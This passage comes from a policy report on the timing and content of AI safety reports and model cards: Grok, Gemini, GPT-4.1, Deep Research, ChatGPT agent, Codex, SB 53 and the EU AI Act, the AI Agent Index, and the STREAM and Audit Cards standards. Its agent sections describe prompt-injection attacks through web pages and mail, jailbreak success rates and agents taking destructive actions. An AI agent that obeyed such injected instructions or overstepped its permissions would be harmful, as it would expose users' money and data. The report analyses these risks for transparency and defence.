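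The card described weaknesses that a company building an email assistant on Grok 4.20 in March would have had to discover for itself. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33 per cent of the time. xAI also reported that the model was more vulnerable than Grok 4.1 to system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) that encourage misuse, with a violation rate of 32 per cent, up from 20 per cent.

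The card also contained an error, despite the extra weeks. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 performs worse than humans on a genetic cloning test, but its table shows the model scoring 67 per cent and the human baseline at 60 per cent.

xAI released the next model, Grok 4.3, on April 30, according to Vals AI's *Grok 4.3*. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* refers customers to xAI's card for the model, so xAI did publish one, but it is unclear when the card first came out. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4.3 through its cloud service and ran its own tests. It found the model less safe than the others it had evaluated and offered the same way, and jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often. Microsoft requires customers to add its own content filter and warns that this will probably not remove all the risks. Testing by a reseller can partly make up for a developer's late or thin report, but Microsoft can only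 do it for models that it chooses to sell.

xAI had become SpaceXAI by the time it launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, written the next day, found no card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, which makes a gap of six days. It would be five if one starts from July 9, the day Musk had given for public access according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). The model was at first available to developers, through the programming tool Cursor and in add-ins for Microsoft Office, with the consumer apps to follow "at a later date". People who use Grok only in those apps therefore had a card before they had the model.

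Grok 4.6 is the first of these releases with a model card dated to launch day. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release on August 12, and the company gave the same date for the EU market in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12 too, but the news site Forkast complained of "the continued absence of a formal model card" in its coverage of the release. Forkast's writer may have looked before the file went up, or missed it, and the developer's date is probably the better evidence. Five days after the release, SpaceXAI corrected several results in the card, including those from safety tests on hacking requests, self-harm and honesty under pressure.

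### Did Google keep up the standard of Gemini 3?

Google published two documents for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more information than earlier cards gave, especially about training data and intended uses. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at misalignment. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card lacked this material.

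Later Gemini models have cards, and where the launch date is known, the cards were mostly on time. The index dates the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro to February 19, 2026 and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash to September 2, the days Google released them. It also has cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but none for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google shelved. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted access. The index dates its card to October 13, but that is the date of an update, and the first version may have come out with the announcement.

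Evidence of a second document is harder to find. Google DeepMind states on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and that its model cards summarise them. On July 29, 2026, the only model listed there was Gemini 3 Pro. By then Google had also released several Flash models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described in the model card as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Google may not have kept the list current, or it may regard the Gemini 3 report as covering 3.1, in line with its policy of one full report per family. That policy is a weaker explanation for the absence of the 3.5 and 3.6 models, although the Flash models are the smaller and cheaper members of the range. Argon came out after that date, so the list can't show whether it got a full report.

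On this evidence, Google still publishes its safety reports on time, as it did for Gemini 3, but it probably no longer publishes a separate full report for each new model.

### What a gap does and doesn't show

A gap measures how long people used a model without the developer's account of its dangers, but it is weak evidence about whether the developer had tested the model. Google and Hendrycks both said that tests took place before any results were public, and nothing published since contradicts them. But outsiders could not check those statements at the time, and a test with no published result is of very little use to a customer.

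A late card often doesn't show whether testing came before release. To show that it did, a developer would have to say when it ran the tests and on which version of the model. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports most results for the "final deployed checkpoint" and says that outside evaluators tested an early snapshot. It doesn't say when either round of testing took place, or whether the final checkpoint is the version that people began using in February. Anthropic's changelog for the Claude Opus 4.6 card does show what changed in the document after publication and on which day, but it doesn't cover the tests.

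A developer can easily avoid a gap by publishing a poor report on release day. If Google had posted its April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, the report would have been on time, but readers still would not have known whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

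## Which releases need a full safety report?

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, it said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Developers, lawmakers and critics had not agreed on what that term meant, and they still use at least five tests to decide which releases need a full report. California and the European Union start from the amount of computing used in training. Developers tend to ask whether the model is more capable than their earlier ones, and whether it has new abilities or gives people a new way to interact with it. Critics also look at how many people will use it. Some companies point to the release stage, as Google did when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a preview.

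### The GPT-4.1 dispute

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented the model as a major improvement for software developers. At first they could reach it only through the API, the interface for building OpenAI's models into other programs. The post compared GPT-4.1 with four earlier OpenAI models (scores in per cent):

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
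| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME '24) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| Hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 49.1 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five models at fixing software but well behind the two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, in science and mathematics. (OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 software problems because it could not run them. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1 per cent, which is still the highest.) Whether it was a frontier model therefore depends on which skill is measured. Software skill matters for safety because cybersecurity is one of the three areas of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, although fixing bugs is only indirect evidence of hacking ability. OpenAI also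 advertised GPT-4.1 as "considerably more effective" at powering agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

The day after GPT-4.1 launched, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release". It gave six examples of releases for which OpenAI had already done so, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 had beaten all four at fixing software. Since o3-mini was a small model, GPT-4.1 can't have been left off the list because of its size. OpenAI was also about to withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, saying that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many key tasks and much cheaper, so customers would be moving from a model with a system card to one without.

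Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more necessary. Some OpenAI customers also minded, including Reece (2025), who didn't want to overreact but found the missing report "a little concerning".

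OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on May 14. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, then gave a fuller defence on X. He said the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) or ways of interacting with it, and was not more intelligent than o3. He wrote that its safety questions were substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

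This is a better argument than the one OpenAI gave in April, because it states the tests. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have made that comparison when GPT-4.1 launched. The argument also covers only what the model can do, and a less intelligent model can still be easier to misuse.

In May, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat reported the main scores, on a scale where 1 is best. GPT-4.1 got 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests and 0.86 on harder ones. It got 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which both o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini did better. None of the tests that VentureBeat listed measured dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, so a month after the model's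 release, readers had some evidence about its safeguards but none about whether it had come near a danger threshold.

### What the laws count

Neither California's nor the EU's reporting duties were in force in April 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

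A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller developer's report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this lighter requirement among the changes to the bill.

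SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide, so each company writes its own test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company uses to meet this requirement, has no explicit test. Its closest equivalent is a list of reasons for updating a report under EU rules, such as a material change in capabilities through further training, or a new use of the model that materially increases risk. An outsider who thinks an update needed a report therefore has little in the framework to support that claim.

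The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25. A model between the two thresholds may therefore need a report in the EU but not in California.

Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as intelligent. But it is a poor measure of danger, and developers have partly changed how they improve models since lawmakers adopted it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify which models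 the law covers. At present they mostly can't, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

### Three models under the same tests

The table treats three test cases as if today's laws applied to them. The first is GPT-4.1. The second is a hypothetical small distilled model, which a developer trains on the answers of a larger "teacher" model so that it becomes nearly as good and much cheaper to run. The third, also hypothetical, is a reasoning model that a developer makes by giving an old base model extra training.

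| Test | GPT-4.1 | Small distilled model | Reasoning model on an old base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: over 10^26 operations | Unknown | Probably exempt | Covered if old and new training together pass the line |
| EU: over 10^25 operations | Unknown, but likelier | Depends on how much of the teacher's computing counts | Likelier, since the line is lower |
| More capable than earlier models | At coding, yes; at science and mathematics, no | Rarely better than its teacher | Often, sometimes by a lot |
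| New abilities or interaction | Much longer inputs, but no new modality | Usually none | Arguably, since it now reasons before answering |
| Number of users | Developers first, then ChatGPT subscribers | Often the largest of all | Depends on price |

OpenAI has not said how much computing it used for GPT-4.1, so nobody outside can apply the legal tests to it.

Two distilled models of the same size with the same scores could fall on opposite sides of SB 53's compute threshold, depending on how they were made. If the developer trains the small model from scratch on the large model's answers, the law seems to count only the small model's own training. If the developer instead cuts down the large model and trains what is left, the large model's original training arguably counts as well, because the small model is then a modification of a "preceding foundation model".

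Suppose the reasoning model's old base took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of training bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. If a more efficient method needs only 10^24 extra operations, the total is 8.1 × 10^25 and SB 53 doesn't cover the model, even if it has become just as good at designing viruses. A capability test would cover it if the developer ran the right evaluations and reported them honestly.

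### Previews, updates and smaller versions

SB 53 makes no exception for previews. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public beta almost certainly counts as deployment. A limited release like Claude Mythos Preview probably does too, if the model is large enough, because the partners received it to secure their own software.

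Version numbers are a bad guide to which updates matter. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, sounds like a minor revision, but Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's framework. OpenAI published a system card for it. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with this release, which OpenAI denied. A month later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5.4 as a "frontier model", so by OpenAI's April 2025 reasoning, that point release needed a report too.

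Similarly, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that it was hard to be confident of this, as it had for Opus 4.5. When successive models are this close to a threshold, a small improvement may be enough to cross it.

Developers often use shorter or shared documents for model updates and variants. OpenAI covered GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a short addendum to the GPT-5 system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google, by contrast, has separate cards for its smaller Flash models.

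A shared card is fine if it gives separate results wherever the versions differ. Smaller versions need their own results more than their size suggests, because companies tend to give them to the most people. In May 2025 GPT-4.1 mini became the default model for everyone on ChatGPT, including free users, while the larger GPT-4.1 went only to subscribers. The scores in VentureBeat's article are for the larger model. The number of users matters a great deal for bad medical advice or poor handling of self-harm, though it may not matter much for threats such as bioweapons, where one capable attacker is enough.

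### Should minor releases be exempt?

A full report takes months of work by people in short supply, including biologists, security experts and outside testers. If every update needed one, developers would have a reason to hold back small fixes, including those that make a model safer. They might also produce long reports that were almost identical to the previous ones, and readers would miss the changes.

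A report on a stronger model can also provide some of the evidence needed about a weaker one. If thorough tests show that o3 can't help a novice make a weapon, and GPT-4.1 is worse than o3 at everything relevant, then GPT-4.1 probably can't either. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 5. But the stronger model's results have to be public, and the new model has to be weaker in each area of risk, not just on average. The argument also doesn't extend to safeguards, so a developer relying on it would miss results like GPT-4.1's on StrongReject.

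The objection about cost is also weaker than it looks, because a report doesn't have to be 200 pages long. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases. Under its 2026 framework, releasing an updated model may trigger "lighter-touch" tests. A company needs such tests to know whether an update is minor, and once it has run them, publishing the results on two pages adds very little to its costs.

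The most serious objection to exemptions is that small changes add up. Ten updates that each raise a score by 5 per cent together raise it by 63 per cent. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, none looks important, and the last full report ends up describing a much weaker model than the current one. Developers can avoid this by comparing every release with the last model that got a full report.

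OpenAI's framework partly does this. It commits the company to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip an update if capabilities have not materially changed "since the last update", so ten small changes would count together. But it can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

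Anthropic's proposals for US law now call for system cards for fewer releases. In late 2025 Anthropic favoured system cards whenever developers deploy their models, with updates after substantial modifications. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring a card only for a model on general release that is "materially more capable" in some area of catastrophic risk than any the company has previously deployed, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Because the comparison is with any deployed model, including those that never had a card, a company could in principle release a series of slightly more capable models without ever having to publish a new card. The proposal addresses this by also requiring a Risk Report like Anthropic's own at least every six months, covering any material changes in capabilities since the previous one. This would prevent small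 changes from going unreported indefinitely, but a customer could still use a model for up to six months before reading about them.

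## How are agents and features built on existing models documented?

A company can change what a model does by connecting it to tools, without releasing a new model. For example, a chatbot becomes an agent when it is given a web browser, a place to run code and access to the user's email. If the company tested only the model without these tools, its report leaves out most of the risks they add.

### What tools change

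A browser exposes the model to prompt injection through instructions hidden in web pages. Prompt injection is a nuisance in a chatbot that can only reply, but it could make an agent logged in to a shop or a bank spend the user's money. Memory gives an attacker more to steal, because the agent may have kept details from earlier conversations. An agent that can run code can also do damage by mistake. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

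Long unattended runs are harder to test because problems may start hours into a task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before it let some staff use the model again.

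Tools can also improve a result. When OpenAI tested o3 on factual questions with a browser, the model did better than in its system card, which reported scores without browsing. Someone who relied on the card would have underestimated o3's accuracy with a browser.

### Deep Research: 23 days without a card

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it immediately, but OpenAI had not published a system card. The next day, in a note added to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said that it had rated the underlying model "Medium" risk and would publish a card when it widened access to the cheaper Plus plan. On February 5 it extended Deep Research to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European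 Economic Area, still without a card.

The card came out on February 25, the day the rollout to Plus users began (Willison, 2025). The 23-day gap was about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks later.

OpenAI's reason was that the first release was limited. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, asked the company and reported its answer in *We're in Deep Research*. He wrote that OpenAI ran its safety tests before any release but thought it had to share the findings only once a model reached Plus, free or API users. Mowshowitz thought this threshold was wrong because anyone could pay the $200 a month. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supported gradual releases but objected that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

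Brundage and Mowshowitz have the stronger argument. A high subscription price limits the number of users, but it won't stop a capable attacker, who can afford it.

OpenAI also could not have pointed readers to a report on the underlying model. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 and gave the public its first access to that model. OpenAI did not publish o3's own card until April 16, 73 days after Deep Research came out.

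The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported two findings that Pro users would have wanted to know earlier. Deep Research was the first model to be rated "medium" risk for cybersecurity, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed it to deploy a model. An outside tester had also used Deep Research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

OpenAI also reported results with and without its protections. In one prompt-injection test that included images, attackers tried to make the agent give a random location as its answer. They succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts (18.5 per cent) before OpenAI added protections and 1 of 38 (2.6 per cent) afterwards, though both samples were tiny. On 55 handwritten tests of whether the agent respected people's privacy, the protected product scored 0.96 and a version that OpenAI called "rails free" scored 0.69.

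Some protections were outside the model. OpenAI stopped Deep Research from building its own web addresses, because an attacker might otherwise trick it into putting a user's password or access key into one. A test of the model alone would not show whether that rule existed.

OpenAI says it completed its framework evaluations before the Pro launch and tested selected risks further before it widened access. It could presumably have published the first results on February 2 and added the rest later.

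### Agents that had a card at launch

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was documenting its agents on time. It published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on July 17, the day ChatGPT agent launched. The product combined Deep Research with Operator, an earlier agent that clicked through websites, and added a terminal for running code and links to services such as Google Drive.

OpenAI organised much of this card around what could go wrong with the product. The agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. When it is logged in to a sensitive site, it pauses if the user stops watching. OpenAI limited what the terminal could fetch from the internet and turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so attackers could not extract anything from it.

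The agent scored worse on some tests than the product it replaced, Operator running on o3. It resisted 67 per cent of attempts to make it fetch private data, compared with 75 per cent for Operator. It refused 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98 per cent. These figures describe the model without the filters, confirmations and other protections around it, as OpenAI points out for the injection tests. Readers therefore know that the model is fairly easy to trick into fetching private data and which protections are meant to compensate, but not how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

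OpenAI's Codex cards cover coding agents. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, OpenAI published one document on both the model and the product. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, and can edit files only in the user's current project. Users can loosen both restrictions. OpenAI also tested whether the model would leave a user's own changes alone and avoid destructive actions. It scored 0.75, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, which still gives developers good reason to keep backups and leave the sandbox on.

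The same card shows why readers need to know which product a model is for when they interpret its score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got 0.519 on OpenAI's mental health test for conversations, well below the 0.684 of the general model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. That would be a serious problem in a chatbot, but OpenAI says it will not put the model in a general chat product and that such tests don't reflect the real risks of a coding tool.

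### The AI Agent Index

OpenAI's cards are unusual. The best evidence on agents in general comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates found with the help of AI search tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth $1 billion. The 30 agents comprise 12 chat tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

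Seven of the researchers used public material to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each specialised in certain fields rather than certain agents, and a second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 replied substantively.

The researchers found agent-specific system cards for four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in a case study in the same paper, they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. For the safety results and outside testing of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they cite the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents but is still a report on a model. Three is probably the fairest count, since the Codex cards do describe the product.

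Much else was missing:

| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with documented third-party testing | 3 of 30 |
| Agents with no documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with published capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Agents that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them | 4 of 30 |

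The business platforms had the most gaps, with no information in 66 per cent of their safety fields, compared with 44 per cent for chat tools. More autonomous products were not reliably better documented. Only four of the 13 agents the researchers classed as having frontier levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

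These figures measure what companies publish, so a company that tested its agent for months but published nothing gets the same blank field as one that never tested it. A vendor may well show results to business customers in private. A filled field doesn't prove good testing either, as the Claude Code entry shows. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and they may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. They also left out specialised agents, such as those for legal work, and most small developers, so the four-in-30 figure doesn't necessarily hold for the whole market.

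### Who should document an agent?

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT agent and the model inside it, so it can test the whole system. Most companies in the Index can't do that. Apart from the big AI developers and the Chinese companies, nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models made by other companies.

Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's browser, Comet. This is worrying because Comet's agent works on its own once the user gives it a task, and security researchers found in 2025 that a malicious web page could make it follow hidden commands. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks. A report on whichever model Comet uses would not replace an evaluation of the browser, because the model's developer doesn't decide what the browser lets the agent do.

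OpenAI supplies the models for HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for sales and marketing software. HubSpot builds the platform, and a business customer sets up the agent and decides whether it needs approval before acting. The customer has no way to inspect the model it relies on, and HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will do with their agents. HubSpot had a security firm try to break in but published neither the method nor the results.

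A sensible division is for each company to document what it controls, and for the company that sells the finished product to also test it as a whole. Only the model's developer can describe the training, and usually only the developer has the money and experts to test whether the model can help with biological weapons. The developer should also publish how well the model resists prompt injection when given a standard set of tools, and say which protections come with the model and which exist only in the developer's own apps. The product maker should report which model version it used, what the agent can access, when the agent asks for permission, how to stop it, and how often attacks on the complete product succeed.

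This is harder to apply to platforms that let customers choose between models, as nine of the 30 agents do. Testing every combination would be expensive, but the company could test the default model and warn that the results don't apply to the others. Customers who configure the agent need not publish a report, but they should still check their own settings, because nobody else knows what they are.

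### Is one report per model enough?

Developers could object that all this is unnecessary if the report on the model is good enough. They already test models with browsers, terminals and other software, and a well-equipped test should reveal more of what a model can do than an ordinary product would. If Claude can't do something dangerous with the best tools Anthropic can give it, it probably can't do it inside a scheduling app. Because so many agents share three families of models, a few thorough reports could cover most of the market without thirty product makers wasting effort on the same tests.

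This is mostly right about dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. In the Deep Research and ChatGPT agent system cards, it warns that different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

The argument is much weaker for safeguards and accidents. No test of a model can show whether a product asks for confirmation before sending money, keeps its memory on or gives web pages access to the user's files. Staufer and colleagues warn that reports covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

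A company building a product on an existing model can refer to the model's report for biology and most other capability tests, and add a few pages on the product's permissions, its protections and attacks against it. It would have to update those pages when the permissions change, even if the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access during tasks and later let users turn on internet access, which OpenAI said brought risks such as prompt injection and leaked credentials.

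## What should a complete safety report contain?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can rely on the developer's report only if it has enough detail to be checked. California and the EU each list the required contents in law. Researchers have proposed standards for how much a developer should disclose about each test, and an investor has proposed a short fact sheet as the legal minimum.

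### What STREAM requires

The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The group included researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy research centre GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The current version has 28 criteria in six categories and applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

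| Group | Criteria | What the report has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability and how; which scores would reassure or alarm; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; how people or a grading model marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; safeguards in place; prompts, tools and attempts |
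| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, who the people were and how they worked; or a reason for having none, and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion; what would have changed it; a forecast; time to consider the results; disagreements |

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20, because it needs no information about graders.

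Under threat relevance, a developer has to describe who might misuse the model and which skill they lack that the model could supply. For full credit, the developer also has to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and disclose whether it chose those scores before running the test. A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one. If multiple-choice questions about laboratory work are easier than the work itself, a model that fails them probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that passes might not be able to either, so a high score is only a reason to test further.

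The sample question shows readers what the test involves. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which included a private test on biological weapons but showed none of its 33 questions, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Citing guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers black out the dangerous parts of an example.

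The format of the questions can change the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio, which makes the test, ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. (SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.)

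Baselines, the scores a model is compared against, matter just as much. Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. STREAM also requires reports to state how much time and which tools the human participants had and, for full credit, how the testers motivated them. Rushed or bored participants do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

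The interpretation group covers the developer's reasoning. A developer has to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it also has to state whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. It has to predict how much better tools and prompting could improve the model over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the model is open-weight. It also has to disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before launch and whether there were notable disagreements about them.

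### How an item counts as met

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further one for full credit. A report earns one point for meeting both, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the number of runs therefore earns nothing for this criterion.

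Assessors grade each benchmark separately but may grade the interpretation once for the whole report. The report itself must contain the information, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body.

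McCaslin and colleagues say a report must meet every criterion before outsiders can properly scrutinise it. This standard is very demanding, and none of the three reports Reed and colleagues assessed met it.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make scoring consistent by having five people grade two reports with a draft, then clarifying its wording. Graders must still use some judgement, such as when deciding whether a description of prompts has enough detail. Reed and colleagues, all of whom helped write STREAM, usually had two people assess each benchmark independently. They settled differences in meetings and sent the results to the companies for comment, but still made a few decisions by majority vote.

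### Who ran the test, and on what terms

A developer can describe a test fully and still mislead readers by leaving out that the testers had only two days, or needed the developer's goodwill to get more work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on the circumstances of testing. It uses "audit" for any formal evaluation by an organisation, including a developer's test of its own model.

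An audit card has six parts:

- Auditor identity: the testers' expertise and background.
- Scope: which version and parts of the system they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the results out of date.
- Method: how they ran the test and how to read the scores.
- Access: whether they could only send prompts or could also examine the model's inner workings, whether safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing they had.
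- Integrity: how the developer chose them, who paid, and what the contract stopped them from disclosing.
- Review: who checked the work and how readers can report errors.

Throughout, the testers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A company can put all this in its system card rather than in a separate document.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these six parts and the three principles of justification, assumptions and limitations, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and method (1.15), and worst on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven of the 20 gave any information on access or resources. Three gave some on integrity, mostly about people hired for human baselines rather than the testers. None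 explained when its results would expire. Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

The survey included reports by METR and the British and American government institutes, and these all scored zero on integrity too. So readers can't assume that independent testers will disclose the terms of their work. Testers may not always be free to disclose them, since developers give them access voluntarily and may require confidentiality.

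Official guidance also rarely calls for disclosure of the testers' access and resources. Only two of the 21 laws, norms and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined did so. METR's guidance and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covered everything else on the list. Guidance from the UK's AI institute covered the testers' identity, scope and method, but not access or integrity.

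### Shorter cards and a fact sheet

Long reports are slow to write, and many people who need them can't understand them. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a short card that developers would display wherever people download a model or buy access to it. The card lists the languages and media the developer tested and, for each benchmark, the ability or risk it measures, the metric, and the score under a plain prompt. It also has a safety section and space for footnotes.

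The sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, shows the limits of this format. It lists nine capability results and one safety result, a score of 80.6 on a combination of six datasets, with "N.A" under metric. Readers can easily see how little safety information there is, but they can't tell from the score what the model refuses to do.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects results already published elsewhere. It shows who reported each score and flags missing test settings, gaps in a benchmark's documentation, and scores that may not be comparable. Researchers can see the technical details, and other readers get a plain-language summary. By design, the software gives no grades or pass marks.

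The analysis covered about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks of many kinds. For 96.5 per cent of the model and test combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold. Some settings may appear in documents that the software did not collect, so the 96.5 per cent figure could be too high.

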